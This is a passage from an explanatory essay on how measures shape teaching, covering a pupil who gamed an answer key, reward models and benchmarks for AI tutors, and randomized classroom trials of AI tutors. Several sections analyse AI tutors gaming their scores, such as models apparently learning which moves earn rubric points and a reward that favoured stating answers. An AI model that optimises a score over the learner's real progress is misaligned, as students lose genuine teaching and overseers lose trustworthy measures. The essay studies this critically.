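Counting decimal places is the correct method for multiplying decimals. Benny would get full marks on a test of the objective "multiplies decimals", and he would score 80 percent on a test with eight products and two sums, missing only the sums. IPI's designers judged a test valid if its questions corresponded to the stated objective, as these questions would. But a pupil can answer all the products without knowing that .7 means seven tenths.

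Benny also got through units for which his rules gave wrong answers. Some exercises began with a model answer in dotted figures, which he traced before spotting the pattern and quickly finishing the rest. One asked for 27 15/100 as a decimal with the 27 already in place, so he only had to copy the 15. Exercises like these overprompted him, though they were part of a mastery programme. When the aide marked too many of his answers wrong, he looked for a pattern in the correct ones and changed his answers to match.

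The key also misled Benny because it listed only one answer to each question. If it listed 1/2 and Benny wrote 2/4, the aide marked him wrong, although he knew the two were equal. He concluded that a right answer could take several forms and that the aide accepted only one. When the aide rejected an answer that was actually wrong, he assumed it too was right in some other form. He gave 1.0 for 2 + .8 and 2 8/10 for 2 + 8/10, and believed they were the same "no matter what the key says". He agreed that finding the expected answers was like a game, "a wild goose chase", and he believed that fractions had "100 different kinds of rules".

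Benny's teacher had little chance of noticing, because the aide returned the work directly to Benny. The teacher would hear of a problem only if Benny raised it, and Benny did not think he had one.

Erlwanger worked with Benny twice a week for eight weeks. When he interviewed him again five weeks later, Benny correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08. But he still gave .07 for .3 + .4 and .7 for 3/10 + 4/10, and explained that the decimal points made the difference. Measuring things did more to make him doubt his rules. Benny was 157.5 cm tall and a friend was 145.5 cm. He knew their heights added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30.

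One case cannot show how many pupils were like Benny. Erlwanger acknowledged that many factors probably contributed to Benny's difficulties and called for studies of other children, but he blamed the insistence on precise behavioural terms, which had produced tests that rewarded correct answers however the pupil had reached them. The case does refute the assumption that a pupil who has passed every test in a careful sequence must have understood the material. Observable behaviour can still be evidence of understanding, since Erlwanger too relied on what Benny said and wrote. He asked Benny to do the same sum in decimals and in fractions, which tests on single objectives tend to keep apart, and to explain his answers.

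### Objectives for tutors

A reward is in effect a behavioural objective written as a number. Scarlatos and colleagues used the predicted correctness of the student's next answer as a reward, so a tutor would score well with a student like Benny on every page of decimal multiplication. Other researchers score the tutor's own behaviour. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task.

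The TutorRL and EDUARDO experiments used the scoring model from *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with seven tasks. The tasks are solving a problem, breaking it into guiding questions, judging whether a student's solution is right, finding the first mistake in it, reaching the right answer after a student has proposed a wrong one, writing the next reply to a student given a plain request, and writing that reply given detailed teaching instructions.

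Writing a reply has no answer key, so the researchers trained a small model to mark replies. They collected pairs of replies and counted the desirable features in each, such as asking a guiding question or probing the student's understanding. A reply that contained part of the solution counted as worse. In its basic form, training reduces

loss = −log σ( r_preferred − r_rejected )

where r is the mark the model gives a reply. If both replies get the same mark, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred reply is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 when it is 2 points behind.

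To test the marker, the researchers used 482 cases in which an expert teacher had improved a novice tutor's reply. The marker scored the expert's version higher 84 percent of the time. General-purpose language models given written marking criteria did so less than 70 percent of the time, and models trained to predict which chatbot replies people prefer did only slightly better than chance. Good teaching therefore needs a different measure from good conversation. It also differs from skill at the subject, since a model specialised in mathematics solved 88 percent of the problems, but the marker scored its replies above the human teacher's only 6 percent of the time.

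The benchmark leaves out conversations longer than ten turns and any attempt to build trust with a reluctant student. Its designers also warn that a tutor trained to raise its score could develop poor teaching habits.

A good mark for single replies is also weak evidence about a whole lesson. In the EDUARDO experiments, Macina and colleagues applied this marker to single replies and had another model judge whole conversations. An untrained Qwen model with 14 billion weights gave away the solution in 98 percent of its conversations, yet the marker rated its replies above a human teacher's 70 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5 percent of its conversations, and the marker rated its replies above the teacher's 75 percent of the time. The single replies continued recorded sessions, while the whole conversations were with a simulated student, which may explain part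 of the difference. But a school that chose a tutor by the marker alone would see little difference between the two models.

In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues criticise benchmarks such as MathTutorBench for favouring the same kind of reply whatever the student needs. Their benchmark, TutorMoments, uses real online tutoring sessions. Experienced mathematics teachers identified moments at which the tutor should have made the work more accessible or pushed for rigour, the researchers' term for asking more of the student. The test uses 520 moments, half of each kind. An AI tutor reads the session up to one of these moments and takes three turns, with a language model playing the student. Another model then describes what the tutor did and labels it.

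The labels are good for support but poor for rigour. When teachers had described a tutor as pushing for rigour, Claude Opus 4.8 detected it 55 percent of the time. When several teachers judged whether a moment called for rigour, they were unanimous in only 63 percent of cases.

### Telling a tutor the rubric

Zhang and colleagues ran each AI tutor twice, once with an instruction to use everything it knew about great tutoring and once with an explanation of the difference between supporting a student, helping too much and pushing for rigour. The table shows how often each tutor pushed for rigour when it should have, and how often it avoided helping too much.

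| Tutor | Rigour, plain instruction | Rigour, with the criteria | Avoided excess help, plain instruction | Avoided excess help, with the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The human tutors in the original sessions scored 0.18 for rigour and 0.50 for avoiding excess help, but the comparison is unfair to them because the teachers had been looking for moments that tutors handled badly.

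Perhaps the models could already teach this way and lacked only a clear statement of the aim. Mager expected much the same of students given a copy of the objectives. But the models may also have found which moves earn points. When given the criteria, most of them asked for justifications 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors, and at moments that called for rigour they adjusted almost entirely by asking for more. A teacher can also demand more of a student in other ways, such as setting a harder problem or leaving the student to work alone.

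A tutor earns credit for rigour if it pushes for rigour without helping too much, even if it also gives support, and the rule for support is just as lenient. A tutor that always gives a light hint and asks "why?" can therefore earn both credits without judging what the student needs. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a tutor's mix of moves differed between moments that call for rigour and moments that call for support (0 means no difference). Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 0.18 while its rigour score quadrupled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from about 0.14 to above 0.3, so at least one model did adapt more to the situation.

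The scores also depend on the judge. For the EDUARDO study, Macina and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 TutorMoments scenes, using a different simulated student and a Gemini model as judge. Given a plain instruction, it scored 0.48 for rigour, compared with 0.21 in the original test. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether real students learn more from tutors with higher scores. Only such a test would settle whether the criteria improved the teaching as well as the scores.

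### What EDUARDO gained and lost

EDUARDO's reward was based on a simulated student's success on a new problem, with two checks against false statements and giving away the solution. The reward did not specify which teaching moves to make, so the moves that became more common after training are a clue to what it favoured. Macina and colleagues sorted the 27-billion-weight tutor's moves into the 13 TutorMoments categories.

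| Move | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for a justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Encouraging and confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Explaining and supplying answers became a smaller share of the tutor's moves because the checks penalised giving away the solution, so other moves had to take a larger share. If these had all risen in proportion, requests for justification would have reached 12.8 percent. They reached 21.8 percent, so the training did more to favour them than discourage the alternatives. The test hid the tutor's words but left the student's in view, so a student who had written down why a step works could use that reasoning. This probably explains why the training favoured requests for justification.

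Macina and colleagues describe this as a discovery, but the model's instructions during training already said that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words.

Setting independent work, on the other hand, fell to 0.0 percent. A tutor that leaves the student to try a problem alone is doing what program writers called fading. Skinner's writers could withdraw their cues over 20 frames because the same student worked through all of them. An EDUARDO conversation covers a single problem and then ends in the test, so there is no later problem on which fading could help. Independent work disappeared because the designers ended the lesson there. A reward computed after five related problems, with a test on a sixth, would at least make it possible for fading to raise the score.

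Encouragement stayed rare because the reward did not depend on it. Macina and colleagues count this as a limitation. The lack of encouragement may do little harm on a single problem, since the experiments on programmed instruction found that confirming right answers added little to learning. But a discouraged twelve-year-old might give up on mathematics, which the simulated student never does because its weights are frozen.

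### When the test matches the teaching

*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) combined 50 controlled evaluations of tutoring systems that came before language models. The median gain was 0.66 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 75th percentile, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the test.

| Test used | Evaluations | Average effect (SD) |
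|---|---|---|
| Developed locally for the evaluation | 38 | 0.73 |
| Both kinds | 3 | 0.45 |
| Standardised (published, district, state or national) | 9 | 0.13 |

The evaluations with standardised tests were also mostly large trials of Cognitive Tutor, a mathematics program, in American schools, and Kulik and Fletcher suspect that schools implement the software less well in large trials. But effects were also smaller on standardised tests when the same evaluation used both kinds of test. In 1997 Koedinger's team found an effect of 0.99 SD on problem-solving tests that matched an early version of Cognitive Tutor, and 0.36 SD on standardised multiple-choice tests. Corbett found effects of 0.71 SD and 0.18 SD for seventh graders on the same two kinds of test. When Kulik and Fletcher compared only evaluations with the same kind of test, no other feature, such as sample size or subject, predicted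 the size of the effect.

Kulik and Fletcher had already excluded evaluations whose tests reused items from the teaching, so simple coaching on the test questions does not explain the gap. The multiple-choice tests may have missed problem solving that students had learned, in which case 0.13 is too low. Or students may have learned to solve the program's kind of problem and little that carried over to other mathematics, in which case 0.73 overstates what they learned. Kulik and Fletcher lean towards the first explanation, but the data are consistent with both. Whether the software is judged effective depends on which explanation one accepts. Slavin, Lake and Groff averaged seven evaluations of Cognitive Tutor, got 0.12 SD and dismissed it as trivial.

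A test that matches the teaching can still be hard. The United States Navy compared two courses for information technology technicians, a 16-week course with the DARPA Digital Tutor and a 35-week classroom course. A third party prepared the tests, which included a four-hour written exam, an oral exam by a review board and troubleshooting in response to actual requests for help. The Digital Tutor's students scored 3.18 standard deviations higher. Only 24 people took part, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the tests were close to the job the Navy wanted done, so it would be hard to object to teaching to them.

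### From "must be measured" to "will be distorted"

Benny's case, the rubric scores and the lost independent work all seem to support a general argument. Anyone who improves teaching by trial and revision needs a score, and every score measures only part of what teachers want. Working to raise the score sacrifices whatever it leaves out, so teaching improved this way will be distorted.

Reinforcement learning cannot run without a numerical score, whereas Skinner's writers had the freedom to read the wrong answers and think about them. But the score doesn't have to come from the student's next answer or from a rubric. A test that students take alone a month later, on problems nobody has taught them, also produces a score, just as Benny's unit tests did.

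Every test leaves something out, but some leave out much more than others. Benny would have failed a question that asked him to add .3 and .4, then 3/10 and 4/10, and to explain why the answers agreed. A strict behaviourist could add this question to the list of objectives, but Benny might then have learned one more rule to satisfy it. The question reveals his misunderstanding only while it is new to him, so a transfer test has to keep changing.

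Training a tutor to raise a score does not necessarily sacrifice everything else, and the claim that it does is the weakest step in the argument. Leaving a quality out of the score may not change it, as happened with EDUARDO's encouragement. The harm is greatest when the wrong behaviour raises the score fastest, as when TutorRL's reward, without its penalty, favoured stating the answer. EDUARDO's test removed the advantage of stating the answer. Researchers can also train on one measure and judge by another, as Macina and colleagues did when they evaluated EDUARDO on benchmarks whose scores were not part of its reward.

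So the premises support a weaker conclusion, that the measure shapes the teaching. How much it distorts the teaching depends on how far the measure is from the aim, and a delayed, unassisted transfer test brings the two much closer.

Such tests are too slow to train on, but developers can use them to judge finished tutors. Researchers need about 250 students per tutor to detect a difference of 0.25 SD between two tutors four times in five. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students, who took a test one week later on both practised and unpractised material. Developers could therefore keep training on quick scores and run occasional trials like this one to check whether those scores rank tutors correctly.

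Even a good delayed test would miss some aims. Erlwanger complained that IPI's precise objectives excluded learning to think mathematically and appreciating the power and beauty of the subject. These aims have observable signs, such as whether a pupil later takes an optional mathematics course, but the signs depend on much besides the tutor and appear years later, too late to use in a training run. A school that cares about these aims therefore has to pursue them outside pupils' time with the tutor.

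## Fair trials: what studies of AI tutors with real students show

Gains in simulation or good ratings from a panel may justify trying a tutor on real students, but only a trial can show whether it teaches them. Fesler and colleagues surveyed studies up to October 2025 and found no strong trial with pupils in American schools. Several large trials have appeared since, in the United States and elsewhere, with results ranging from a gain of 0.26 SD to a loss of 0.37 SD.

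### What a fair trial needs

Students who choose to use a tutor differ from those who don't. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona were offered Goblins, a mathematics site with an AI tutor that can talk and draw. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less, but the regular users may simply have been keener. Assigning the tutor at random puts keen pupils in both groups. Researchers often assign whole classes, because a teacher cannot easily teach one room in two ways. The precision of the result then depends mainly on the number of classes.

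Researchers also have to say what the comparison group did and for how long. A tutor that works better than no practice may be no better than a worksheet. In Suppes and Morningstar's California study, students at the comparison school did better than students using the computer drills because their school had added classroom arithmetic. To test the AI itself, researchers can compare the same program with and without it.

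Students should take the final test without the tutor, because the unrestricted chatbot in the Turkish experiment raised practice scores but lowered exam scores. Someone other than the tutor's maker should write the test, and students should take it after a delay, because quick gains can fade.

A trial also needs to record how much students use the tutor, because a tutor that makes no difference may have taught badly, or students may never have opened it. Researchers normally compare all the students assigned to the tutor, including those who ignored it, with all those who were not. If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.30 SD but only a fifth of the assigned students use it, the average gain for the assigned group is 0.06 SD. Dividing 0.06 by 0.2 gives the users' gain of 0.30 SD, provided that the offer had no effect on the students who ignored it.

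### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of Guided Learning, a tutoring mode in the Gemini app, in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the mathematics classes, 24 of 48 overall, to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their usual lessons, so both groups spent the same time on mathematics. All the teachers received the same one-day training before they knew which classes would use Gemini.

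The teacher introduced each Gemini lesson, and pupils then worked in pairs on one device, one typing while the other took notes. Afterwards the class discussed the lesson and the teacher summarized it. Oxford MeasurEd, an outside firm, wrote and administered the tests. Half the questions covered that term's topics and half covered broader mathematics, which reduces the advantage pupils get from a test that closely matches their lessons.

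Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval, 0.03 to 0.49, is wide for a trial with 1,763 pupils because there were only 48 classes. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress. That figure is so large because it assumes that pupils in poorer countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year.

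According to attendance records, 69 percent of pupils in the Gemini classes had at least 12 hours with Gemini, as Google had asked. For these pupils, Google estimates a gain of 0.38 SD, which is roughly 0.26 divided by 0.69. This calculation assumes that a pupil with 11 hours learned nothing from Gemini, so 0.38 is probably too high.

Grade 8 pupils with Gemini scored about 0.35 SD higher than those without it, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini scored 0.08 SD lower. Only 16 classes were in grade 7, so the small loss may be due to chance, but the overall gain came from the 32 classes in grade 8. Pupils who were already good at mathematics also gained more. Google estimates that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.05 SD.

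Lessons in the trial ended on 5 December 2025, and data collection ended only five days later, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials. Novelty may also have helped, since teachers said that pupils rushed to class and asked to "play with the lab". Yet pupils sent more messages in the seventh week than in the second, and the share of their conversation aimed at getting an answer, as classified by a Google model, fell from 25 percent in the first week to 1 percent by late November. Neither trend suggests that pupils were losing interest.

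Google led the trial of its own product, and Fab AI, a partner organisation, led the evaluation. The researchers registered their plan of analysis in advance and did not score the tests themselves, which left Google less room to influence the result. The cause of the gain is harder to establish, because Gemini classes got tablets or computers, work in pairs and a new lesson structure all at once. Google credits the teachers as much as the technology. Clark would have asked for a comparison class that followed the same lesson plan in pairs, using a textbook.

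### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, launched its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. Khanmigo relies on OpenAI's technology, according to LA School Report, and Khan Academy set it up to ask guiding questions and withhold answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades, where pupils who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their existing remedial sessions. Pupils in the other grades had the usual remedial teaching.

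The usual teaching usually involved computers. In those sessions, four schools used only practice software, ten combined it with small-group teaching or worksheets, and four used none. Attendance was 94 percent in both groups, so the program changed what pupils did in the sessions without changing how often they came.

Pupils who improved enough left the remedial sessions, and by the last term about 40 percent of the sample had done so. Oreopoulos and Low kept these pupils in the analysis. Dropping them would have meant removing the pupils whom the program had helped most and comparing the rest with a control group that still included similar pupils.

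On the district's regular mathematics test, pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD a year more than the others. The extra gain was an estimated 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more, though the difference between the years could easily be due to chance. The implied gain for a pupil who took part throughout the second year was 0.14 SD. Khan Academy uses each pupil's scores on the same test to pick their exercises, so the practice may match the test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from the state examination, which Khan Academy doesn't use to pick exercises.

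These gains look like those from Khan Academy without a chatbot. An earlier study that did not assign pupils at random found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time best, compared with 0.0072 in Tennessee. Among pupils with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills scored higher, but those who chatted more did not, after adjusting for skills mastered. Neither comparison rules out a contribution from the tutor, but practice on Khan Academy alone could explain the results.

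A simple explanation is that pupils used Khanmigo too little. Usage records show that nearly all of them tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, when feedback should help most. Oreopoulos and Low also sorted what pupils wrote during exercises in the second year.

| Kind of message | Share |
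|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Question about mathematics, or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off the subject | 9.3% |

One pupil asked for an essay on the history of pizza. Another, who had already got the question wrong, wanted the answer because they saw no point in trying again. Replies that gave only an answer are harder to judge, because even a willing pupil will reply briefly to a tutor that keeps asking questions.

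In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat open by itself when the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, says that his organisation had no part in designing or running the study, and he prefers to stress the 0.14. He told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the study had highlighted "how much motivation matters".

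Pupils used the AI tutor even less in another trial. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that researchers tested whether support from a human tutor would get more pupils to use an AI tutor. In one district's after-school programme, pupils averaged about two minutes a week on the AI tutor without a human tutor's support and three minutes with it. Schools had expected two 30-minute sessions a week. A test at the end of such a trial shows almost nothing about how well the AI teaches.

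### An assistant for courses in Maryland

Before the University of Maryland offered its own AI assistant to all 40,000 students, the provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study it. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected. In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They paired or grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly assigned 15 of them to add the assistant.

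Final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant in comparisons between sections of the same course, and 0.29 SD lower across all courses. The second estimate is weaker evidence because it was significant only at the 10 percent level. The abstract of the version published in October 2026, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 SD figure. Recorded participation, which includes quizzes, discussion replies and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 SD. Grades fell more than twice as much for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

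Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students offered the assistant ever used it, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. The abstract leaves this out. Most of the use was in one or two science or technology courses. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors ended the term with its tutoring mode switched on.

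Arithmetic supports his doubts. If the assistant lowered grades only for the students who used it, a loss of 0.29 SD across everyone means that users lost 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 SD. The same division gives 6 SD for participation. A chatbot that students opened once or twice could not plausibly have effects that large.

So either the offer affected students who never opened the assistant, or the two groups of classes differed for other reasons. Liu and colleagues point to the wider use of AI at the university. Perhaps some students took an official assistant as permission to use ChatGPT, or instructors moved activities off the course website. But with 30 instructors, one or two strict markers in one group could also shift its average a good deal. This is more likely with grades than with a common test, because the instructors knew which group they were in and may have marked their own students.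 Bartanen thinks one could reasonably dismiss the estimates because of the low use alone.

The trial is still informative about the assistant as the university introduced it. Of students' requests, 74 percent sought information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent concerned practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 percent asked for feedback on the student's own work. A university that offers such a tool should not expect students to use it as a tutor. But the 0.37 SD figure is poor evidence that AI tutoring does harm.

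### LearnLM and human tutors in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. It tested LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching. Pupils answered multiple-choice questions in short units. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of the pupils always received a written hint about that particular mistake. The other 74 went into an online chat, randomly assigned each time to one where a human tutor wrote the messages or one where LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace.

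| Help after the first mistake | Right on the same question, second attempt | Right on any question left in the unit | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 66.7% | 25.0% |

The second attempt is a very poor measure of learning, because the pupil has just discussed that question, as TutorRL's simulated student had, and has one fewer wrong option to choose from. The last column is a better measure because it shows how pupils did on a new topic without help. Pupils taught by LearnLM with a human tutor did 5.5 percentage points better there than pupils taught by a human tutor alone, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The evidence for an advantage over written hints is stronger.

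This measure is only one question, though, asked soon after the chat. Because the same pupils switched between human and LearnLM sessions, the trial also could not show the effect of spending weeks with either one. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the gap between the two kinds of session would have narrowed.

The trial tested LearnLM under the supervision of 17 human tutors, all qualified teachers. They accepted 74 percent of its 3,617 messages unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors. Their most common reason for changing a message was to adjust the pace before a pupil became frustrated. LearnLM would keep asking why an answer was right after the pupil had got it and wanted to leave. A pupil using LearnLM alone would not have had a teacher to make these changes.

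### Newer and stronger comparisons

The cleanest test of an AI tutor so far was shorter. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports on NUMI, a practice platform that Oreopoulos and three colleagues used with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, also in Hamilton County, in March 2026. When pupils logged in, the software randomly gave them the platform with or without an AI tutor. Everyone had the videos, exercises, immediate feedback and worked solutions. The software also required some pupils, chosen at random, to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

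The AI tutor slowed pupils down. On the first exercise, they completed about one question fewer and spent 1.6 minutes longer on each question. But they were right more often, and after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. Under the rule of three, pupils completed 4.6 more questions on the first exercise, and many more of them reached three right answers in a row. On its own, though, the rule did not clearly raise scores on a test one week later. A 1960s program writer who judged by the error record would have been pleased with both changes.

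On that test, pupils with both the AI tutor and the rule scored about three percentage points higher than those with the rule alone on the question that matched their first exercise. The two groups did equally well on the matching question from a topic they had not practised, as expected if the AI tutor caused the difference. The gain was only marginally significant, and the researchers compared several groups on several questions, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, it is about as large as the gain from the practice itself, and the whole treatment was a single lesson.

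Other trials compare AI tutors with good human teaching. *StudentBench* (2026) covers 2,383 people preparing for the mathematical and verbal parts of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. They took a test, had a session with one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutor, and then took a second test of the same length on the same concepts. AI and human tutoring produced statistically equivalent gains. This is a stronger finding than "no significant difference", which many comparisons in the 1960s reported. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen margin, so a small, noisy trial will usually fail it, though the same trial could easily find no significant difference.

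*StudentBench* is weaker evidence for ranking individual tutors. If each person took part once, dividing them among the 13 AI tutors would leave fewer than 190 per tutor, too few to distinguish tutors that differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. The second test followed the tutoring, so the equivalence may not last.

Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson from an AI tutor built for their course and another in an active learning class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports better results with the tutor, and Oreopoulos and Low put its gains at roughly double those of the class on an immediate test. An active learning class is a demanding comparison, and a much better one than an unspecified lecture. But the study covered only two lessons and tested students immediately, so it doesn't show what they could do a month later.

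### Beside the trials of the 1960s

Some of the new trials last much longer than the old ones. Doty and Doty gave their students two weeks with a program and the large economics trial ran for about three weeks, whereas the Khanmigo trial lasted two school years. But most of the new trials tested what students remembered within about a week of the teaching, whereas Ashford tested music students three years after their programmed course. The longest delay in the new trials was the summer break in Tennessee. Pupils who had used Khanmigo in the first year showed no detectable advantage the following autumn, though they had gained so little that the researchers could not tell whether the gain had faded.

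Recent studies describe their comparison groups more clearly. Oreopoulos and Low listed what each school did in its ordinary remedial sessions, which many researchers in the 1960s left out. Their control pupils often had good practice software too, so a gain of 0.06 SD over them may be worth more than the same gain over a class with no machines. The Sierra Leone comparison is more like the older ones, since one group got devices and the other had ordinary lessons.

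Novelty cannot explain the Khanmigo result, because the larger estimate came in the second year, but it could explain part of the gain in Sierra Leone. Kulik and colleagues found almost no novelty effect on achievement in college computer courses, but children who had seldom used a tablet at school may have reacted more strongly than American undergraduates.

Suppes evaluated his own drills, and Google took part in both the Sierra Leone and the British trials. Those two trials produced some of the more favourable results, while the independent Khanmigo trial found a small benefit. Self-interest does not explain the whole difference. In Sierra Leone, teachers ran the lessons and pupils used the tutor as planned, whereas pupils in Tennessee could ignore Khanmigo. The University of Maryland also tested its own tool, with its provost as a co-author, and published an unfavourable result.

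AI tutors also change during and after trials, so the results partly describe versions that are no longer current. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone lessons, and Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo since the Tennessee lessons ended. A school in 1965 could buy the same printed program that researchers had tested, so the evidence stayed relevant as long as the program was in print.

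### Tutors trained on learning, tested on simulations

The trials tell us little about reinforcement-tuned tutors, because most of the tutors in them were not trained to teach in that way.

| Trial | Tutor | What prepared it to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (Eedi) | LearnLM, made from Gemini 2.0 Flash | Training for teaching, written instructions and a human tutor's check |
| Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Guided Learning mode; Google says it built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini |
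| Tennessee (Khanmigo) | A tutor based on OpenAI's technology | Set up to guide and withhold answers |
| Tennessee (NUMI) | A language model inside a practice platform | Designed to avoid direct answers and give structured support |
| Maryland | GPT-4o | Course materials; tutoring mode usually off |

Google's models come closest. Google calls the version of LearnLM in the British trial "fine-tuned for pedagogy", but its accounts of the two trials do not describe what reward, if any, it used to train the models. It may have used reinforcement learning, as it did for LearnLM in 2024, but the 2024 training rewarded the tutor for behaving as instructed rather than for what students learned.

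Researchers have mostly used simulated students to test tutors whose reward depended on a student's answers, such as TutorRL and EDUARDO. Tests with people have been small or indirect. For example, two university students ranked replies from Scarlatos and colleagues' tutor. In Taipei, real students sat an exam after an algorithm had chosen their exercises, but the chatbot they used had not been trained with that kind of reward. Adak and colleagues find very few studies across the field that measure transfer or delayed retention in people.

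The simulations leave out much of what happened in the classroom trials. A simulated student always replies, and a training conversation may run to 16 turns. In Tennessee, the median pupil wrote nothing to Khanmigo in most of the sessions that contained a mistake. When pupils did write in such a session, they sent a median of three messages. Simulated students also don't tire of questions, so nothing in EDUARDO's training discouraged it from asking them, and it learned to ask for justifications in about a fifth of its moves. The British tutors often had to step in because LearnLM's questions were wearing real pupils out.

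Researchers could now test these tutors on people fairly cheaply. They could put two versions of one model into a platform like NUMI, give both the same written instructions, and train only one on learning rewards. Pupils would be randomly assigned to one version and take a test without the tutor at least a week later. Because both versions would already be competent, the difference might be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, the researchers would need about 1,600 pupils per version. The total of 3,200 is roughly half the number who took part in the NUMI trial.

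## Why schools dropped the machines, and whether AI tutors face the same pressures

Schools largely gave up programmed instruction even though it usually taught about as well as ordinary lessons. Various writers have blamed the publishers, the teachers, the pupils, the psychologists and the schools themselves. Some of these explanations fit AI tutors better than others. AI tutors can answer unforeseen questions and are cheap to revise, but they still need teachers, time in the school day and pupils willing to use them.

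### The boom and the collapse

Much of the money came from Cold War spending. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American politicians and military leaders blamed the schools for the country's apparent lag in technology. Congress responded with the National Defense Education Act of 1958. *The Technocratic Momentum after 1945, the Development of Teaching Machines* (Tröhler, 2013) reports that the Act set aside 70 million dollars a year for equipment to teach science, mathematics and foreign languages.

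By 1962 buyers could choose among 65 teaching machines, and nearly 200 companies were in the business. The cheapest of the leading models was the $20 Min/Max, from the encyclopaedia publisher Grolier. Pupils pushed sheets of paper through it with a pencil eraser. Grolier sold 100,000 of them in two years. Time magazine reported during the boom that a machine built to Skinner's design cost $157.50 and that Norman Crowder's AutoTutor, which held up to 5,000 frames on microfilm, cost $1,250. Buying one machine for each pupil in a class of thirty would have cost $600 with the Min/Max and $37,500 with the AutoTutor.

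Publications rose and fell with the market. Tröhler's counts cover the rise in English and German.

| Publications | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| English articles and chapters using the term "programmed instruction" | 23 in 1957 | 379 in 1962 |
| German works with "programmed instruction" or "teaching machine" in the title | 6 in 1960 | more than 170 in 1963 |
| Popular articles on the subject | 65 in 1960–64 | 5 in 1970–74 |

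These figures measure magazines' attention, which fades when a subject is no longer new, even though a school could go on using a book it had bought in 1963. The machines did disappear, though, and Tröhler adds that textbook publishers gave up fill-in-the-blank texts from the late 1970s.

The machines disappeared because books did the same job. Maltby's (1964) master's thesis, *The Mathematics Teacher Shortage, Class Size and Programmed Learning*, describes an experiment in which Lewis Eigen gave 77 eighth-grade boys the same 65-item program on a machine or in one of two book layouts. The three groups did equally well on tests immediately afterwards and two weeks later. Encyclopaedia Britannica Films, one of the largest producers of programs, sold its programs only as books, with a plastic mask to cover the answers.

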